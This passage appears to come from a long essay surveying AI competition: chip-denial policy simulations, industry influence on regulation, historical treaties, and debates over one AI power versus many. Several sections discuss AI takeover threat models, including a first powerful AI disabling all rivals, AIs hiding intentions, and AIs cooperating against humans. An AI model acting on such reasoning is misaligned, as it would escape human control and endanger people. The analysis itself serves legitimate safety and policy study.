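One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of new infrastructure. In the medium version, the leader learns a fifth less from deploying its AI, puts a fifth less of its income into hardware, and sees the annual growth rate of its technological lead fall by four percentage points. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", uses standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The weak version changes the model half as much as the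 medium one, and the strong version one and a half times as much.

The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years, and the average delay when it did not.

| Policy | Strength | Prevented, AI lead reinforces itself | Delay | Prevented, no such effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
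| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

When a lead in AI reinforces itself, neither policy does much at this point. That result depends heavily on the size of the policies Sytsma chose. The self-reinforcing growth rate could be as high as 50 per cent a year, with a typical value around 25, and even strong denial subtracts only six percentage points. A policy that subtracted 30 would have done far better, though it is unclear whether any government could achieve that. The figures for leads that do not reinforce themselves come from only about 80 runs.

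When a lead is self-reinforcing, strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time if it begins early, compared with 11.5 per cent if it begins at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that when a government acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The other runs support this less clearly, because in them strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

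In the model, self-reinforcing leads took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. A follower that began its response on the first day and took as long as the EU did would start enforcing it in the seventh year. Sytsma therefore recommends preparing options in advance, so that a government can act before it is certain. But the modeled leader never retaliates, and a real one might treat early denial as an attack.

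### What weakens the response

Waiting to regulate AI is riskier because some governments are becoming more dependent on the companies they would have to regulate. In September 2026, the American advocacy group ARI and its allies told the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do (ARI 2026). Campaigners for regulation have a reason to stress this, but governments learn much of what they know about such models from the companies that build them. Outside auditors help less if the companies choose and pay them. A ministry that needed a company's AI to pay pensions would also find it hard to threaten to switch it off.

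Companies can also spend part of their gains on protecting them. If a company spends 1 per cent of its revenue on politics and its revenue triples every year, its political spending will grow 81-fold in four years. Over the same period, a regulator's budget that grows by 5 per cent a year will increase by about 22 per cent.

Money from the AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards.

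Anthropic's own influence on legislation is harder to judge. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). By early December lawmakers had published two new proposals tougher than the FRONTIER Act, so at least in this case, a company's early draft did not settle the terms of the debate.

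Fear of falling behind rivals affects governments as well as companies. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the postponement, a minister from Cyprus called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The missing standards were also a practical reason for delay, so it is hard to tell how much fear of competition contributed. When a government relaxes a rule to stay competitive, it also gives companies in other countries an argument for relaxing the rules there.

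Some early decisions are hard for later governments to undo. If a company releases an open-weight model, a ban a year later would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Laws can also close off options. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. That is a long time in AI development. None of the three proposals under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.

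### Institutions that acted in time

Governments have sometimes acted before the worst happened. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, and it took effect in January 1989. Every UN member eventually joined, and scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

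Thirteen years passed between the first warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, but the damage built up slowly enough for governments to limit it. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI resembles CFCs in one of these respects, since few companies can build the most advanced models. But states may hope to dominate their rivals by building more advanced AI, and no state had that reason to make more CFCs.

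The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because it asked states to give up something that might have helped them win a war. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, little more than five years after his decision. But it provides for no routine inspections, and half a century later governments still have no reliable way to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The ban may have discouraged other states, although many armies doubted that the weapons were useful anyway.

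AI could speed up government too. MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to remove bureaucratic obstacles to its use before the most urgent decisions arrive. The steps that people keep for themselves would limit the gain. Suppose a new rule takes 10 months of analysis and drafting and 14 months of hearings, negotiation and voting. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the rule would take 15 months instead of 24. Enforcement might gain more, because AI could check a company's records continuously. But that AI would have to be trustworthy, and it might well come from one of the companies under inspection.

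Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, with COVID already spreading across the country, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president's declaration of a national emergency. Lawmakers might act just as fast after an AI disaster, but a gradual loss of people's influence might never produce an event shocking enough to prompt them.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

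On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Montreal Protocol took more than twice as long after the discovery of the ozone hole, even though its negotiators could build on an earlier convention. UN members took eleven months, from September 2024 to August 2025, to get from a general promise of a scientific panel on AI to agreed terms for it, and the panel has no power over anyone. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to keep pressing countries to act.

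Governments might agree within a year to a statement of principles or a system for reporting incidents, since they could do so without giving up much. Inspections of American and Chinese data centres would need the consent of both governments, and I don't expect them to agree that soon.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published on 9 November, was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The alerts might help governments notice problems sooner. The promise of testing is weaker, because signatories can dispute when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google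 and Meta did not sign, so the signatories have as much reason as before to fear that restraint will make them fall behind.

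## What could check the competition, and at what price

The Paris Call is not binding. An agreement that bound every rival would need someone strong enough to enforce it, and an enforcer that powerful could itself do great harm. How much of that danger people should accept depends on how bad the future would be if nobody checked the competition.

### What an unchecked future might be worth

Bostrom's bleakest example, from *Superintelligence*, is a rich economy with no conscious beings in it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Digital workers there outsource parts of their thinking to specialised programs, and each step makes them cheaper to run. If collections of such programs turned out to be cheaper than whole minds, competition would leave only the programs, and perhaps none of them would be conscious. Production and science would then advance with nobody to benefit.

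Robin Hanson gives a more favourable picture in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a software emulation of a particular person's brain. Copies would be so cheap that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running one, and ems would work for most of their waking hours in an economy that doubled every month or so. Hanson still expects most of them to find their lives worth living. Nearly all would be copies of fewer than a thousand people unusually good at their work, and they would live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease.

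Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios could be two stages of one history. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy brains before they know how to redesign them, so the copies, or ems, keep most of their human drives. Once engineers learned which parts of a mind a job doesn't need, employers could start removing those parts, as Bostrom fears. Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two in calendar time.

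Even a happy population of ems is hard to value. If a trillion ems each had a fiftieth of the welfare in a very good human life, their total welfare would be twice that of ten billion people living such lives. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer the ems, but many people would not.

Carlsmith has doubts about both the bleak view and the hopeful one. He thinks pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he finds this less plausible than the idea that consciousness comes with intelligence. Competitors have reasons to cooperate with their equals but much less reason to be kind to the weak. Still, a competitive world need not be monotonous, since its inhabitants would keep inventing new strategies. He compares it to wild nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. He thinks people should not simply let such a world happen, because it could plausibly be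 "really, really bad."

When a listener objected that markets reward whatever people want, Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. Unconscious agents that wanted only staples and paperclips could trade with one another in a thriving market.

A rough calculation shows why this disagreement matters. It values the best achievable future at 1 and an empty one at 0, and assumes a remedy that either works, giving a future worth 0.9, or turns into a permanent tyranny. The table gives the chance of success above which the remedy is worth trying.

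| | Tyranny is worth 0 | Tyranny is worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked future is worth 0.1 | 11% | 43% |
| Unchecked future is worth 0.5 | 56% | 71% |

Someone who shares Bostrom's fear could reasonably accept a remedy that would probably fail, but someone whose view is closer to Hanson's should want one that is more likely than not to work.

### Whether competition among AIs would produce cooperation

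In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge argues that unchecked competition might give AI systems reasons to treat others well, which would make it less frightening. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced the rest. Energy spent on one ability is unavailable for another, so organisms specialise. When a species becomes very common, selection also favours others that can exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

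Human values came from competition too. A group whose members help one another can beat the same number of individuals fighting alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideals such as justice and honour. Millidge expects a society of AIs to face similar problems and perhaps reach similar solutions, but only under certain conditions.

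| Condition | Why it supports cooperation | How advanced AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can join forces against a stronger one | One agent could become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from trade | Partners do better than enemies | Agents with single, opposed goals have little to trade |
| A need to deter cheating | Honesty and loyalty help to keep partners together | If AIs could read one another's thoughts, nobody could cheat |
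| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AI would probably remember better than people do |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | AI would probably communicate faster |
| Limited computing power | "Do not steal" saves working out every case | AIs might calculate exactly when stealing pays |

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why power and reputation matter. In each round, two partners get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both respond to any betrayal by cheating forever, each does better by cooperating as long as the chance of another round is above 50 per cent. But if one partner is so weak that its retaliation only cuts the stronger one's later score from 3 points a round to 2.5, the stronger one does better by cooperating only if the chance of another round is above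 80 per cent.

Several readers doubted that this kind of cooperation would preserve anything people care about. One pointed out that corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished agents that care about a friend for the friend's own sake from agents that find friendly behaviour useful. The second kind will betray a partner once cooperation stops being useful, and a clever one will notice immediately when that happens. A third cited how humans have treated other species, which have too little power to demand better.

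Millidge conceded much of this, replying that competition *can* produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but not systematically. Cooperation might be common among AIs but exclude humans, or bear little resemblance to the values humans think of as good.

Human evolution is also weaker evidence than it looks. We would probably have approved of most values that competition gave us, whatever they were, so we can infer little from our approval about what it would produce next time. Millidge's argument is a good reason to doubt that a competitive world would be uniform or constantly at war, but a much weaker reason to think people would fare well in it, especially once they have little to trade and cannot punish anyone.

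### A world government

Assadi examines three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future. The first is a world government with a monopoly on force. It could ban a practice that brings economic or military advantage, so that those who did without it would no longer fall behind. For example, it could forbid companies from making so many copies of digital workers that the workers' wages fall to subsistence. But a world government might not make such choices, or might make them badly.

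In Goedecke's retelling of Alexander's essay on Moloch, only a "Gardener" with authority over everything could protect human values permanently. A dictatorship that enforced cooperation at home would be weaker than neighbours that pursued only wealth and power, and they would eventually destroy it.

States might create a world government peacefully by giving existing international bodies real power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seems to be seeking a bomb, but cannot use force. Assadi thinks a new ideology could also unite the world unexpectedly. Someone in the year 600 guessing which state would come to rule the whole Middle East would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

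The other possible check on the competition is conquest. One country might become strong enough to conquer the rest by outgrowing them, or by continuing to grow while they stagnated. It might not need a larger economy if it alone had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles.

No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the growth of political units over the millennia from bands of hunters to superpowers might suggest that a world state comes next. If one did form, it would have to last. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse each century, it would have only about an even chance of surviving for 7,000 years. Even a government that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

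Competition could also continue inside a single ruling power. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that nobody can fully unify a mind or a state, so such a ruler would still contain rival parts. Millidge gives the example of a pharaoh whose general, sent to conquer new land, wants to become pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, but a message to the nearest star system takes more than four years, so distant copies would have to act alone and might come to want different things. Parts of a large mind could also start reproducing for themselves, which Millidge compares to cancer.

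### Coordination among several powers

Several powers could stop selection without a common government if they all gave up an advantageous practice and policed one another. Assadi takes a small-scale example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

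The fishers could see one another's boats, and none of them could hope to control the whole sea. Rivals with transformative AI may have neither advantage, because they can hide their work in data centres, and a power that cheats successfully might come to dominate the others.

An agreement could survive a few small holdouts for some time, because a slight advantage in growth rate takes many doublings to become a large lead. That would give the signatories a chance to respond, provided they noticed and still cared.

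Technology might make agreement easier by helping leaders avoid mistakes. Assadi suggests that Germany, Russia and Austria might have held back in 1914 if their governments had foreseen a total war instead of a limited one. An AI adviser could estimate the consequences of a decision and keep negotiations going when tempers rise. Reliable lie detection, if anyone invents it, could let leaders show they are not bluffing.

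Greater wealth might also check the competition. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity gives people more to seize from their neighbours but also makes them care less about seizing it. The second effect may be stronger, because people's desire for extra money falls quickly as they get richer. But this is a fact about modern human psychology, and competition could favour digital minds that never felt they had enough.

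Rivals also need a reason to keep their promises after their power has grown. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining a climate treaty should pay a large deposit and lose it if they broke the rules. Deposits could work for other treaties too. If a state would gain $30 billion by cheating and had a 60 per cent chance of getting caught, a deposit of more than $50 billion would make cheating unprofitable.

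Deposits would not deter a state that expected cheating to give it lasting dominance, because dominance would be worth more to it than any deposit it could afford. Whoever held the money would also have to be able to refuse a powerful state that demanded it back.

### Defence that is much cheaper than attack

With a strong enough defensive advantage, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked, without a world government or a treaty. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had something like this advantage. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but for thousands of years they lacked ships that could reach remote islands. A few Andamanese groups still live by hunting and gathering.

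The sea stopped protecting most of the Andaman Islanders once outsiders had better ships. Britain established a penal colony there in 1858, and imported diseases killed most of the Great Andamanese. A defensive advantage may therefore last only until someone invents a way around it.

The expansion of the universe might eventually provide a lasting check on competition. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, it will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. Any power that still held its territory by then could do as it wished. To last that long, though, its members might have to give up a great deal of present consumption.

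In a separate essay on worlds of one AI or many, Millidge points to a danger that arises before rivals have settled in space. If defenders there have the advantage once they are well established, a power could win most of the universe just by preventing its rivals from launching probes, even if those rivals remained perfectly safe on Earth. It might have to do this for thousands or even millions of years, perhaps by controlling most of the sun's energy.

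On Earth the contest could end much sooner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first sufficiently powerful AI tries to disable all others. A second AI survives only if its defence is ready before the attack comes, so preparing the attack must take longer than the second AI's lag plus the time it needs to prepare its defence.

In one example, which treats all three times as uncertain, an attack takes 30 days on average, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15. The chance that only one AI survives is then about 0.3 per cent, but it would rise to 50 per cent if the average lag were 27 days. The model does not depend on the unit of time.

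More spending may help defenders. If a computer system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker succeeds 99 per cent of the time, because the defender has probably repaired a different flaw. If the defender instead repairs 99 of them, the attacker succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. A well-funded defender could therefore be fairly safe if it starts early, but it might never finish the repairs if it starts late.

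A strong defence would also protect cruel governments from outsiders trying to rescue their subjects. Of the three conditions, it does the most to stop one community from overriding another's choices, but the least to help people born into a community that mistreats them.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi assumes that competition will choose the future if all three conditions fail. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least

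P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each condition has a 60 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The table gives other values.

| Chance that each condition fails | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 6% |
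| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |

A person equally confident in each condition would have to be more than 78 per cent sure of every one to put the bound below 1 per cent. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. He does not recommend any particular figures.

The second and third probabilities need care because they assume that the earlier conditions have failed. States too suspicious to form a world government would probably struggle to keep a demanding treaty as well. If that raised the second probability from 60 to 80 per cent, the bound would rise from 22 to 29 per cent. The figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is false, the original bound falls to 17 per cent.

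The bound could be too high, because competition might not determine the future even without the three conditions. For example, humane actors might copy their rivals' methods without losing much, or selection might be too slow. If competition determined the future in only 70 per cent of cases without the conditions, the bound would be 15 per cent.

The full probability could also be much higher than the bound. A world government might do nothing about selection, or a treaty might cover the wrong practices. If competition still determined the future in a quarter of the cases where at least one condition held, the total would be 41 per cent. An evolutionary future could turn out well, so even an accurate figure would not be the probability of a disaster.

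### Bargaining over shares of the future

Powers with different values could divide the future instead of fighting over it. Millidge suggests that AIs locked in a stalemate might agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. One reader of his talk described how the AIs could instead merge. If an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has 99 per cent of the bargaining power and one whose goal is to make staples has 1 per cent, they could become a single AI that gives the two goals weights of 99 and 1. Both might gain by avoiding the losses of a conflict.

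Different values can make a deal easier. One power might want to keep Earth and its neighbouring planets as they are and not care about distant galaxies, while another wants as many galaxies as possible. If they fought for everything with even odds, each would have a 50% chance of getting what it wanted. If they agreed that the first would take the solar system and the second the rest, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

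Rival powers that made a deal would have to check that each was keeping it. Inspections can reveal more than the inspected side is willing to show, such as the design of a weapon. One answer is an information barrier, a device that measures an object and shows inspectors only whether it is a nuclear warhead. Cryptographers have a more general tool called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

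Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that advanced chips occasionally save snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its work. They would also have to know where all the chips are, which is harder if some are in secret data centres.

Rivals might go further and build machines to enforce the deal. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that the parties design together and that would act against whoever broke the agreement. But it would be hard to trust the other side's engineers. In 2015 an annual contest for deceptive programming asked entrants to write information-barrier software that looked honest but could be fooled. The winning program looked harmless but could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling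 weapons it had kept.

AI systems might trust one another more easily if they could read each other's code. Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied simple programs that cooperate after checking how their counterparts will respond. But today's AI systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, and Assadi doubts that future systems of this kind would understand their own "code" much better than we understand our brains. AI could also become better at hiding intentions than at revealing them.

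Bargains fail for a different reason with an actor that values expansion for its own sake, like Carlsmith's locusts. Such an actor has little use for what peace would save. It might accept a truce while weak, but it would have no reason to keep it once strong. The same is true of a state that cares only about having more than its rivals, because one side can grow in relative size only if the other shrinks.

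Such an actor may not yet exist in pure form. One of Carlsmith's listeners pointed out that people are likely to meet "half-locusts" first, and these might still prefer some deals to war. Carlsmith expects competition to keep pushing them towards valuing growth for its own sake. It is therefore better to make bargains early, while most parties still want something they can get from peace.

### The price of control

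If bargaining with an actor is impossible, the remaining options are to stop anyone from creating it or to keep it too weak to matter. That could mean limits on reproduction, technology, military power or travel into space. Carlsmith compares such control to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of it.

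Whoever had the power to enforce these limits could also use it for other purposes. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a worldwide dictatorship might last far longer than past dictatorships. Its subjects and officials would have no free neighbouring countries to show them that life could be better. It could also let its economy and science decay without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought stagnation might make such a regime more stable, because forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous.

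Well-meaning rulers could make their mistakes permanent. A world government that formed in 1800 and could preserve its founders' values would probably have kept slavery and denied women the vote. AI that never aged and could correct any drift in its goals would preserve a moral error as reliably as a moral truth. People might leave room to change their minds later, but a government that lets its goals change freely could drift back towards whatever competition rewards.

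Stagnation is a danger even without a dictator. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, a research charity, gives the example of the boards that approve experiments on human subjects. She thinks they have gradually expanded their role in ways that hold back research. Hanson worries that a world government would decay like an old company, but with no competitor to replace it. A stagnant civilisation would probably lose to a more competitive one from elsewhere in the universe if they met, though Carlsmith guesses that there is nobody close enough to meet.

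Assadi adds that efforts to prevent value erosion may not achieve much, because the more strongly competition shapes history, the less anyone's decisions can affect the outcome. He measures what can be done by how much the best reasonable effort would lower the risk. If an effort cut the chance of value erosion from 22 to 20 per cent but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by 3 percentage points, it would do more harm than good unless value erosion was considerably worse than the tyranny. He therefore thinks coordination among several powers may be more promising than a world government.

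### One power or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many powerful AIs would be safer than one. One reason is that some of them are more likely to be aligned. Another is that people might gain influence by allying with AIs, as small countries often do by joining alliances. A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that even if humans could not defeat either of two rival AIs, their help might decide which one won.

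Having many AIs also gives people more than one attempt at alignment. Millidge points out that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. Developers instead learned from earlier systems whose failures they could survive. If no AI can take over the world, a badly aligned one may do only limited damage before its rivals or owners stop it.

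Weaker powers can also unite against a leader. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which larger empires grow faster but other players combine to hold them back. An essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) similarly argues for letting AIs hold one another accountable, as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. Duettmann adds that a single power would be a tempting target for thieves and ambitious insiders, and that fewer outsiders would look for faults in its AI. Even trying to create one could provoke rivals to attack first.

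The first argument against having many powers is that any one of them could cause a disaster. If each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of releasing an engineered plague, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one release per decade would be about 10 per cent with 10 powers and 63 per cent with 100. Good values in most of them would not help much if a single failure could kill everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that many powers could be more dangerous to humanity than one if AIs fought long, ruinous wars.

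The AIs might also stop competing and cooperate in ways that harm people. One of Millidge's readers compared people's position to that of a wild animal that strays into a town, where the residents act together against it despite their own quarrels. The aligned tenth of AIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example could then face a united, misaligned majority. Having many AIs helps people only if the AIs remain real rivals, or if the aligned ones have something the majority needs.

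Fewer powers may be safer than many. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Liam Patell of GovAI found, in a game-theoretic model, that competition between states can leave citizens' welfare intact under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Two powers have fewer opportunities to release a plague than a hundred would, and they can watch each other more closely. But no third power could restrain them if they decided to fight or to divide the world between them.

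People may have little choice between a single winner and many powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many powers but suspect that a single winner is quite likely, because the leader could probably attack before the next AI had prepared a defence. Millidge leans towards expecting many powers, because the leading developers are closely matched and training a successor takes months. He notes that security measures that stop a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop an aligned one from defeating its misaligned rivals. Good computer security therefore makes many powers more likely, whatever its designers intend.

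The dangers also arrive at different times. Most of the risk from a single power comes at the start, when it either has good values or does not, while the risk from many powers continues for as long as they compete. Suppose a single power carries a one-off 50 per cent risk of disaster, and competition carries a 1 per cent risk per decade. The cumulative risk from competition would reach 50 per cent after about 690 years. On these figures, many powers would be much safer over a century or two but much more dangerous over several thousand years, unless they found a way to reduce the risk.

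Several powers can unite later if they find a form of government they trust, but a single power that turns out badly may never allow itself to be divided. This favours keeping several powers for now and using the time to build limited common rules, such as a ban on engineered plagues and inspections of the largest AI projects. Waiting is risky too, because competition may change what the powers want before they agree.
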